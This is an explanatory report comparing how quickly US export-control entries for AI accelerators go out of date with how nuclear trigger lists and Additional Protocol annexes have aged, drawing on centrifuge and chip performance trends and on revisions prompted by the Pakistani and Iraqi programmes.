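# How fast AI hardware control lists go stale compared with nuclear equipment lists

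## What are equipment lists, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

Governments that want to stop a dangerous technology from spreading rely heavily on equipment lists. These lists cover the machines, parts and materials that a builder would need, and attach a duty to each item. Exporters need a licence for anything on a control list, while states must report the items or activities on a declaration list to an inspecting body. Nuclear lists go back to the early 1970s. Lists of hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer, and the main one dates from October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

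An equipment list goes stale when its descriptions no longer identify the equipment that matters. This happens because the equipment keeps changing, while the text stays the same until someone amends it. How fast a list goes stale depends partly on the pace of the technology, which differs between uranium plants and computer chips. It also depends heavily on whether the drafters described an item by its purpose or by its performance.

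### The equipment

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning a gas containing uranium at great speed, so that the slightly heavier molecules move towards the wall and the lighter ones, which carry the uranium-235, stay nearer the middle. Each machine does very little of this work, so a plant needs many. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU). The same kind of machine can make fuel for power stations or material for weapons.

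Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which can serve as bomb material, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant separates the three chemically, behind shielding and with remotely operated equipment. Purex has become the usual process. According to the *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998), the equipment annexes to an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Purex plants perform similar functions even where their particular equipment differs.

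An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying numbers and adding up the products. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. Analysts often compare data centres using Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. They give a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

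High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits right beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. Without it, a fast chip would be idle much of the time.

Advanced packaging joins several chips and memory stacks into one unit. This lets a manufacturer build a product larger than a single piece of silicon can be, and makes it less clear what counts as one chip. CSET (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) explains that the US rules count the performance of everything on a circuit board together, so a manufacturer gains nothing by splitting a powerful product into several weaker pieces on the same board.

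A number format is the way a chip encodes numbers. 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats use 16, 8 and 4 binary digits for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip designed for them can process more of them each second. An accelerator's speed figure therefore means little without the number format.

### The lists

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, allows its members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. These are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that material stays in peaceful use. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or processing such material, but the treaty does not define that phrase. In 1971, fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. The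 Zangger Committee's list is called a "trigger list" because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards, according to the committee's papers, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

"Trigger list" here means the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a second, overlapping club of exporting states, though the Zangger Committee still keeps its own. The Group first published its guidelines for specifically nuclear items in 1978. Its dual-use list followed in 1992 and covers items that have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a weapons programme considerably. The Group says the dual-use controls are also meant to prevent nuclear terrorism. Both clubs decide by consensus, and their lists take effect through each member's export law.

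The Additional Protocol, by contrast, gives the IAEA information about more than nuclear material, which the agency wanted after inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) became the standard text for these wider agreements. Its Annex I lists fifteen activities, including assembling gas centrifuges and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export or import a state reports.

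The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the main export control list for AI hardware and gives each controlled item a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and, in a separate paragraph, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Both entries grew out of the October 2022 rule, which BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes as a control on advanced chips and the computers built around them.

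The entries describe the goods, and other parts of the regulations settle which destinations need a licence. The destination rules have changed a lot. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew that scheme in November 2026. It also restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It still relies on the old descriptions of the goods, since it applies to hardware under 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

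No treaty list of AI hardware exists. Proposals for one tend to combine the declarations and inspections used in nuclear controls with the performance thresholds used in the American chip rules.

### Asking and telling

The effect of a gap depends on the kind of list. If a control list omits a dangerous item, exporters can ship it lawfully, and a later amendment does not bring it back. If a declaration list omits the item, inspectors do not know about it, whether or not it has moved, and they may confidently draw the wrong conclusion from reports that look complete.

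The second kind of gap is easier to repair later. Annex I covers activities that go on for years. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states, for example, requires governments to describe the scale of operations at each location where an Annex I activity takes place. Once an amendment adds an activity, governments must also report factories already engaged in it. This works less well for Annex II, which covers shipments. The *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms* include one US form for reporting an export and another for confirming an import, and a shipment made before the amendment may never appear on either.

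BIS has tried to keep some control over chips after export. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that begins to serve the restricted companies on a large scale needs a licence, even if its chips arrived lawfully and for another purpose. This controls how the chips are used, though, and it depends on somebody finding out who the customers are. A control list that relies on information learned later starts to need a declaration list as well.

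Parts of one are appearing at the national level, in two measures that don't require reporting to an international inspectorate. The new US rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts American-owned recipients, which must instead report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

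### Purpose and numbers

On the nuclear side, entry 3.1 of Annex II in the *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* covers remotely operated machines "especially designed or prepared for use in a reprocessing plant" and meant for cutting up irradiated fuel. The entry specifies no speed, size or capacity.

Paragraph a of entry 3A090 defines the chips it controls almost entirely by numbers. The February 2025 text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. TPP is roughly operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip area that counts under the rule.

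A fuel chopper that works twice as fast has the same purpose as the old one, so it needs the same licence or report. Even a change of technique may not matter, since the note to the entry names shears as the usual tool and lasers as a possible one. Likewise, a centrifuge that enriches twice as fast is still a centrifuge. The entries therefore take no account of the improvement. An inspector who only counted centrifuges would think a plant full of the new machines had half its real capacity, so people who assess such plants also need the SWU.

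With chips, the outcome depends on whether the old product was already above the threshold. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100 chips, which makes one H100 worth roughly 16,000 TPP, more than three times the main threshold. A successor with twice that TPP would be controlled just as the H100 is. But a gaming chip with a TPP of 3,000 is outside the entry, and a successor at 6,000 is inside it, though the customers and the games may be the same. Gaming chips get lighter treatment, but they are still covered. A fixed threshold of this type covers more ordinary products as they improve. It misses chips that score below it but are still useful, because a buyer can combine many of them or because they are good at something the threshold does not measure.

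The nuclear phrase "especially designed or prepared" works because it picks out equipment with hardly any other customers. Few people outside reprocessing want a remote-controlled machine for chopping irradiated fuel. But chips for AI are in telephones and cars, and an accelerator that trains a model for weapons research could also train one for translation. If BIS controlled every chip "especially designed or prepared" for AI, the rule would cover a large part of the electronics trade, so BIS has to use numerical thresholds as well.

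In practice, the two types overlap. The dual-use list relies on numerical specifications for much the same reason as 3A090 does, since its items have many innocent buyers, and even Annex II defines nuclear-grade graphite partly by its purity. 3A090, in turn, depends partly on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If not, the entry applies only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. As evidence of a chip's intended market, CSET points to features that only a data centre would need and to the maker's own advertising.

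Numerical limits still require judgement, even though a compliance officer can in theory read a chip's TPP off a datasheet but has to infer its purpose. According to CSET, contract chipmakers cannot readily work out TPP or performance density from the design files they receive, and mostly rely on what the customer tells them.

Purpose-based entries can also go stale, though more slowly, when people find new ways to do the same job. In February 2020 the Zangger Committee expanded its description of machines that breach fuel cladding, the metal casing around the fuel. A list that names chopping, cutting and shearing still covers a machine that chops better, but it may not cover one that opens the fuel in some other way.

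### Three kinds of staleness

A list is stale by omission when a dangerous item is missing from it. For example, after the October 2022 rule, Nvidia and other designers lawfully made chips for China that fell below the rule's thresholds. BIS came to believe that some of these chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models.

Over-capture is a form of staleness in which a list covers ordinary items. In November 2025, for example, the Zangger Committee had to clarify that its controls on heavy water, which also has uses outside the nuclear industry, apply only to exports for nuclear reactors.

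Measure failure is a form of staleness in which the quantity a list measures no longer tracks what matters. The 2022 rule set a threshold for how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia designed its products for China to stay below that threshold, and BIS dropped the measure a year later.

Measure failure and omission share an example here because a bad measure is one of the ways dangerous items come to be missing from a list. They are still separate problems because their remedies differ. An omission may need only a new line or a lower threshold, but when the measure has failed, lowering the threshold can add over-capture to the omission. According to CSET's account of the 2023 revision, cutting the TPP threshold to 1,600 and changing nothing else would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control. BIS added performance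 density and the data-centre test to keep most of them out.

Counting every amendment as a sign of ageing would overstate how fast the AI list goes stale, because some rule changes have other causes. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to case-by-case review of exports to China for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that fall below certain limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. Entry 3A090 already described the H200 well, but the government had changed its policy on who could buy it. The November 2026 restrictions on remote access dealt with a problem that rewording the hardware entry could not have fixed, since a Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia imports no chips.

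The revision interval is the time between two consecutive revisions of a list. The revision lag is the time from when a problem appears to the revision that addresses it. If a government revises its list every January, the interval is a year. If the next revision addresses a problematic chip, the lag is eleven months for a chip released in February and one month for a chip released in December. The lag can also be much longer than the interval, since a revision may not address an old problem.

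## How fast does the technology change on each side?

Centrifuges and chips can be compared by how much their output grows each year and how long it takes to double. If output rises from A to B in n years, the yearly growth factor is the nth root of B/A. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the natural logarithm of that factor. For example, a machine that becomes eight times as productive in six years has doubled its output three times, so its doubling time is two years and its growth is about 41 per cent a year.

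Both technologies improve in jumps, although the calculation assumes steady progress. Centrifuges improved mostly when engineers found a stronger material for the rotor, the part that spins, and chips improve when a new generation ships. Even so, the average rates of improvement are far apart.

### Centrifuges

Centrifuge research has been secret since 1960, so outsiders have to estimate what each machine can do. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) gives figures for a series of machines, drawn from company briefings, interviews and intelligence reports. The P machines are Pakistani versions of Dutch and German designs. The TC machines belong to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company that grew out of the same work, and the AC100 is American. Many of the speeds and lengths for the later machines are Glaser's estimates.

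| Machine | Period of the original design | Rotor material | Rotor speed (m/s) | Rotor length (m) | SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zippe | 1940s–50s | Aluminium | 350 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| P-1 | 1960s–70s | Aluminium | 350 | 2.0 | 2–3 |
| P-2 | 1960s–70s | Maraging steel | 485 | 1.0 | 5–6 |
| P-3 | Early 1980s | Maraging steel | 485 | 2.0 | 12 |
| P-4 (TC-10) | Late 1980s | Maraging steel | 500 | 3.2 | 21 |
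| TC-12 | 1990s | Carbon fibre | 620 | 3.0 | 40 |
| TC-21 | 2000s | Carbon fibre | 770 | 5.0 | 100 |
| AC100 | 2000s | Carbon fibre | 900 | 12.0 | 330 |

Glaser estimates that the German original of the P-2 produced about 5.5 SWU a year around 1970, and the TC-21 100 around 2005. Output per machine therefore rose 18-fold in 35 years, which is about 9 per cent a year, or a doubling every 8.4 years. Because Glaser dates the machines only by decade, the true period could be several years longer or shorter, and the growth rate could be anywhere from 7 to 11 per cent. His estimates also stop in 2008. If the TC-21 is still the best machine in large-scale commercial use, the same gain is spread over 56 years, and the rate drops to about 5 per cent.

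Physics explains part of why centrifuge technology changes slowly. In theory, a centrifuge's maximum output rises in proportion to its length and to the fourth power of its rotor speed, so a small increase in speed should raise output a lot. But a very fast rotor throws so much of the gas against its wall that the middle is almost empty. Beyond a certain point, according to Glaser, output rises only with the square of the speed. In his simulations, a machine like the P-2 reaches 47 per cent of its theoretical maximum, while a five-metre machine spinning 50 per cent faster reaches 26 per cent. The second machine's theoretical maximum is 28 times higher, but its simulated output is only 16 times higher.

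A centrifuge rotor's material limits its speed. Aluminium allows about 350 metres a second, maraging steel (a very strong alloy) about 500, and carbon fibre well over 500. Two changes of material therefore account for most of the gains in speed since the 1950s, and longer rotors account for much of the rest.

American centrifuges have improved slowly. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the US programme's third-generation machines were achieving about 200 SWU a year by the late 1970s. That is twice Glaser's figure for Urenco's best machine of the 2000s. The AC100, which derives from American designs of the 1970s and early 1980s, reaches 330 to 350. Output therefore grew by less than 2 per cent a year over three decades, a rate at which it takes nearly 40 years to double. Much of the stagnation was by choice, because the US government abandoned its centrifuge plant in 1985 and the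 work resumed only much later.

The American case also shows that an average growth rate is a poor guide to any particular plant. In the late 1970s, the gap between the American and European machines was larger than Urenco's total improvement over the next thirty years.

### Reprocessing and the possible breaks

American chemists developed the Purex process in the late 1940s, and the Savannah River plant in South Carolina began using it on a large scale in 1954. Operators dissolve the used fuel in acid and mix the solution with an oily solvent. The uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent, most of the waste stays in the acid, and a further step separates the two metals. France's plant at La Hague still uses this process, and Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho around it.

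Over seventy years, reprocessing has improved mainly in the equipment around the chemistry. Newer plants have better vessels for mixing and separating the liquids, produce less waste, and do more maintenance by remote control. Some newer versions of the process keep part of the uranium with the plutonium, so the plant never produces pure plutonium. A growth rate would mean little for these changes, because early plants already recovered nearly all the plutonium in the fuel and left later ones little room to improve.

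Laser enrichment could still make this slow record a poor guide. It has been a candidate for decades, though nobody yet runs a commercial laser plant. A finely tuned laser excites uranium-235 but not the heavier isotope, which could allow a smaller plant with fewer stages. The American enrichment company USEC gave up on one version in 1999. Global Laser Enrichment, a venture of Australia's Silex Systems and Canada's Cameco, finished a large-scale demonstration of another in 2025 and has applied for a licence to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded it $28 million, compared with $900 million for each of three other enrichment companies.

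Other alternatives to the centrifuge have stalled at an earlier stage. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI, 2008) noted that France and Japan had demonstrated chemical enrichment in pilot plants but not on an industrial scale, and that plasma processes had not been used on a large scale.

Electrorefining would replace Purex's acid and solvent with a bath of molten salt. An electric current carries uranium through the salt from the used fuel to an electrode. The US national laboratory in Idaho has treated fuel from a closed experimental reactor this way since 1996. In September 2025 the reactor company Oklo announced plans for a commercial recycling plant in Tennessee, which it hopes to open in the early 2030s. Electrorefining equipment has little in common with the equipment in a Purex plant, so a switch to it would matter more to people drafting a control list than any change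 to Purex so far.

Additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, affects how people make the parts but not what the parts do. Commercial printers already work with maraging steel powder. A state that could print good components might need fewer of the specialised machine tools and foreign suppliers that export controls depend on. Rotors are hard to print, though, because a thin tube spinning at 500 metres a second can tolerate few of the pores and rough surfaces common in printed metal. The best rotors are also made of carbon fibre rather than metal. There is no public evidence that any enrichment plant uses a printed rotor.

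### Accelerators

Nvidia's data-centre chips are the natural series to measure because they make up over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. The speeds below are in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second, and are "dense", meaning that the chip performs every operation. Manufacturers tend to quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data and are often double the real figure.

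| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 32 | 0.9 | 2,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 80 | 2.0 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 | 2,000 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 16,000 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,000 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 16,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8 | 36,000 |
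| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 140,000 |

The V100 row uses Nvidia's data sheet (2019), and the A100 row uses a similar Nvidia sheet, whose 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for integers. Both rows use the version with the most memory. The H100 and H200 speeds are approximate and were calculated by dividing a TPP of 16,000 by the bit length. Their memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The B200's speeds come from the cloud company Verda. For Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia publishes totals for a rack of 72 chips. Dividing these totals by 72, and the sparse ones by a further two, gives the same dense figures for one chip as Verda's. The last row uses Nvidia's specification for a single Rubin chip. The TPP column gives the highest result across the number formats.

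TPP rose 70-fold in the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, which is 60 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI finds roughly the same rate since 2015 across a much wider range of chips. An earlier estimate in Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, is equivalent to about 35 per cent a year, which is still about four times the growth rate of European centrifuges.

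New generations have also arrived closer together. The A100 came three years after the V100, and the H100 two years after the A100, while Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each followed their predecessor by about a year. TPP rose by a factor of 1.7 with Blackwell Ultra and 2.3 with Rubin. Since the H100, it has grown by an average of 72 per cent a year. For someone maintaining a list, the size of each step may matter more than the average, since a list can be reasonable in the spring and a chip twice as powerful can come out by the autumn.

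Only some of the progress that Nvidia advertises is of this sort. Nvidia says a Blackwell Ultra rack has 70 times the AI computing speed of an H100 system, but the rack holds 72 chips and the H100 system holds eight, so each new chip is less than eight times as fast. The comparison also sets 4-bit operations against 8-bit ones. Weighting operations by their bit length, as TPP does, reduces the gain to a factor of 3.75 per chip, which is still large for three years.

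A chip's specifications can change after its announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* listed the B200 at 10,000 teraflops in 4-bit arithmetic, whereas SemiAnalysis and Verda give 9,000. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, but Nvidia's page now gives 19.2. Differences of 10 or 13 per cent hardly affect a growth rate over nine years, but they could move a chip above or below a threshold.

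Chips have become faster partly by working with shorter numbers, but this source of growth is running out. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's operations per second, and the usual formats for AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room below that. A chip's TPP doesn't change if its speed exactly doubles each time the numbers halve in length. Rubin's TPP does rise with shorter numbers, because its designers favoured the short formats by more than that. It is only four times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but nearly nine times as fast in 8-bit.

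Google's chips are keeping up with Nvidia's. The seventh generation of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which puts it near a B200. Google's mix of chips can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second, and that the total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than one shipped a quarter earlier.

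Huawei, which lacks access to the most advanced foreign manufacturing, is further behind. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs roughly 800 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic by outside estimates, somewhat less than an H100 from three years earlier. In September 2025 the company promised a new Ascend generation about every year. The gap is wider still in large installations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A list therefore has to cover two groups of chips that improve from different starting points, and a threshold based on Nvidia's newest product could leave out most of what China makes.

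### Price and total capacity

A chip's speed matters less to a buyer who can afford more chips. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip, the H100, did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 32 per cent a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years.

The recent trend is faster but very uneven. Epoch AI measured performance per dollar by dividing the combined TPP of all the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The fitted growth rate is 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), which means doubling about every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year. Performance per dollar grew at just 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled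 in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone measuring the trend in early 2024 might have concluded that performance per dollar was stable while other parts of the technology changed.

Performance per dollar also varies widely between buyers, which the average doesn't show. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar in 2025. Google's sixth-generation TPU gave nearly six times the H100's, but that figure overstates Google's advantage because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price Nvidia's customers pay includes Nvidia's profit.

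Total AI computing capacity grows much faster than the performance of individual chips or their performance per dollar. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. A later Epoch AI estimate has the stock tripling in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Growth in the combined computing power of new chips has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but that is still a doubling every nine months. If the typical chip improves 1.6 times a year, better chips and higher production each account for a factor of about 1.6 in this annual growth.

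If the world's stock of AI computing capacity triples in a year and few old chips retire, two-thirds of the capacity at the end of the year is new. A declaration list that failed to cover the chips added that year could leave an inspector with no record of that two-thirds. In an industry growing at 9 per cent a year, a similar failure would leave out about a twelfth.

Epoch AI counts the chips that companies have sold, some of which are not yet running, and most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also uses data-sheet speeds, which real workloads seldom reach. Errors of this size matter less for the growth rate than for the size of the stock. The stock could be growing as slowly as centrifuge output only if the estimates were wrong by a large margin that widened rapidly every year.

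### Where chips are slow and nuclear technology has jumped

The comparison so far has used the measures on which chips have improved fastest. The next table shows that other features of the same Nvidia chips have improved more slowly. The figures for the European centrifuges are Glaser's estimates, and those for the American centrifuges come from Glaser and Nuclear Engineering International.

| Quantity | Change | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
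|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per centrifuge, American (SWU a year) | 200 → 340 | c. 1978–2008 | 2% | 39 |
| Output per centrifuge, European (SWU a year) | 5.5 → 100 | c. 1970–2005 | 9% | 8.4 |
| 64-bit speed per chip (teraflops) | 7.8 → 33 | 2017–2026 | 17% | 4.3 |
| Memory per chip (GB) | 32 → 288 | 2017–2026 | 28% | 2.8 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 0.9 → 19.2 | 2017–2026 | 40% | 2.0 |
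| 16-bit speed per chip (teraflops) | 125 → 4,000 | 2017–2026 | 47% | 1.8 |
| TPP per chip | 2,000 → 140,000 | 2017–2026 | 60% | 1.5 |

The chip measure that improves most slowly, speed with 64-bit numbers, is also the most erratic, but it still improves about twice as fast as European centrifuges did. Traditional scientific simulation uses 64-bit numbers, but AI has little need for them. Nvidia cut 64-bit speed to about 1.4 teraflops in Blackwell Ultra, less than a fifth of the V100's, and then raised it to 33 in Rubin. Blackwell Ultra is also far slower than the B200 with 8-bit whole numbers, at 165 trillion operations a second compared with 4,500, though it is faster with 8-bit floating-point numbers. A chip that is better for AI can therefore score worse on a measure used in an older rule.

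Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, rising 21-fold while TPP rose 70-fold. The two also don't always rise together. The H200 had 43 per cent more bandwidth than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Blackwell Ultra had no more bandwidth than the B200, and Rubin then increased it 2.4-fold. Until Rubin, bandwidth grew about 31 per cent a year.

Memory bandwidth per chip has improved slowly, but here again the total has grown much faster. The combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown by 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

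Energy efficiency improves at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's figures, the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which works out to an improvement of 32 per cent a year.

The machines that make the chips change most slowly. Researchers began experimenting with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on silicon, in the 1980s, and chipmakers started using it for mass production in about 2019. The Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of these machines, shipped the first of the next type, which prints finer detail, at the end of 2023. The machines are huge, have very few buyers, and are used only to make chips. In those respects they are more like centrifuges than like the accelerators they help to make, so a description of their purpose should last longer.

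Nuclear technology has not always changed slowly. Before centrifuges, the main method of enrichment was gaseous diffusion, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers in enormous plants. Centrus Energy, an American company that promotes centrifuges, says they use 95 per cent less energy for the same enrichment. That would be a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency, about as large as the gain from the V100 to a chip somewhere between the B200 and Blackwell Ultra.

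The enrichment industry took decades to switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) still identified two remaining diffusion plants, one in the United States and one in France. The French plant had a capacity of about 10 million SWU a year, and Nuclear Engineering International reported a plan to replace it with a centrifuge plant of 7.5 million SWU a year, which could be expanded if there was demand. Both diffusion plants had closed by 2013. Averaged over the more than half a century since the first practical centrifuges, the energy saving is less than 6 per cent a year.

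That average is misleading for a state building its first plant, because it can go straight to the better method. A centrifuge plant can be small and needs little electricity, so it is much easier to hide than a diffusion plant. Inspectors faced a different problem as soon as someone outside the established suppliers could build a centrifuge plant, long before the last diffusion plant closed.

Pakistan advanced quickly using other people's designs. It began in the mid-1970s with the design that became the P-1, at 2 to 3 SWU a year, and by the mid-1980s had reportedly developed the P-4, at 21 SWU a year. That would be growth of about 24 per cent a year, close to the growth in memory on Nvidia's chips. Glaser warns that the evidence for the more advanced Pakistani machines, and even for their existence, rests largely on one journalist's reports. If those reports are right, a newcomer with access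 to other people's designs can advance almost three times as fast as the industry that produced them. A list that keeps pace with the leading manufacturers will usually be ahead of such a newcomer, because the machines the newcomer acquires are already familiar.

Old nuclear equipment also stays dangerous for much longer than old AI hardware does. In 2006 an Iranian official described his country's centrifuges as 180 centimetres long with a rotor speed of 350 metres a second, which is essentially the Dutch design of the 1960s and 1970s. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year needs either about 2,000 of these machines or about 50 TC-21s. The plant with the older machines is bigger and more conspicuous, but it makes the same material, and the amount needed for a bomb does not rise as centrifuges improve.

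AI accelerators soon stop being used to train leading models. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs from several companies, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It also found that an older Nvidia generation tends to fall below half of the company's total stock of computing power over a similar period. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed collection of chips quickly falls behind.

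An old AI chip matters less each year if governments are worried about a rival getting ahead, so a control list could raise its thresholds as newer chips come out. But the chip stays just as useful for a fixed task, such as designing a weapon, and better algorithms may make it more useful. A list meant to prevent such uses would have to keep its old entries, as nuclear lists do, while adding new ones much more often.

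## How often have the nuclear lists been revised?

The Zangger Committee's first trigger list, which the IAEA published in September 1974, was short. For enrichment, it named equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes but barely specified which machines and parts that meant. An annex gave brief definitions. The committee has put most of its later work into this annex and calls each change a "clarification". In principle, a clarification only explains what the phrase already covered, which probably makes it easier for the committee to reach the consensus it needs.

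According to the committee's papers, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, the committee added plants for making heavy water and a few specific items of enrichment equipment in December 1978. It added detail on gas centrifuges in February 1984, to take account of a decade of technical development, on reprocessing in August 1985, and on gaseous diffusion in February 1990.

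Pakistan bought much of the equipment for its first centrifuge plant before the 1984 clarification. From about 1976, buyers working with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, ordered valves and gas-handling equipment from Swiss companies and steel tubes from a Dutch one. A British company sold them inverters, which supply the centrifuge motors with current at the right frequency. Some suppliers and officials argued that the trigger list covered complete centrifuges but not their parts. Britain put the inverters under national control in 1978, after a first batch had left the country.

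The vague wording helped Pakistan, but it is hard to say how much. A government that wanted to stop a purpose-made rotor tube could have relied on the 1974 phrase, so the wording was more of an excuse than a legal obstacle. Inverters also drive textile machinery, so even a carefully drafted list of specifically nuclear items would have missed an ordinary inverter. The committee's account of the 1984 change mentions technology but not Pakistan. Still, if the problem was how the list treated parts, the revision lagged by about eight years, and Pakistan was already enriching uranium by then.

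### Iraq and the dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place, according to the Group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). In 1990 a committee of the non-proliferation treaty's review conference urged suppliers to coordinate their controls on items that the treaty does not mention but that matter for weapons, such as tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

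Inspectors then uncovered Iraq's weapons programme. According to Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, it had relied heavily on imports, many of them dual-use goods that no nuclear list covered. Iraq used such goods to build items that were on the trigger list. More clarifications would not have helped much, because the goods were not specially designed for nuclear work. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the Group therefore agreed on a separate dual-use list, which had some 65 items according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The same revision aligned the Group's trigger list with the Zangger Committee's more detailed one.

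Iraq had also been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, says Iraq chose the method because it was relatively simple and because Iraq could buy material for the magnets without running into export controls. The Zangger Committee added detailed entries for electromagnetic separation in April 1994, in its largest expansion of the enrichment section, which also added aerodynamic, chemical, laser and plasma methods. The Group did not list the equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, the feedstock for the electromagnetic method, until 2000.

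That was nine years after the discovery in Iraq and more than half a century after the method's first use. The lists had gone stale because their drafters had overlooked an old method that the leading nuclear states no longer wanted, not because of any new technology.

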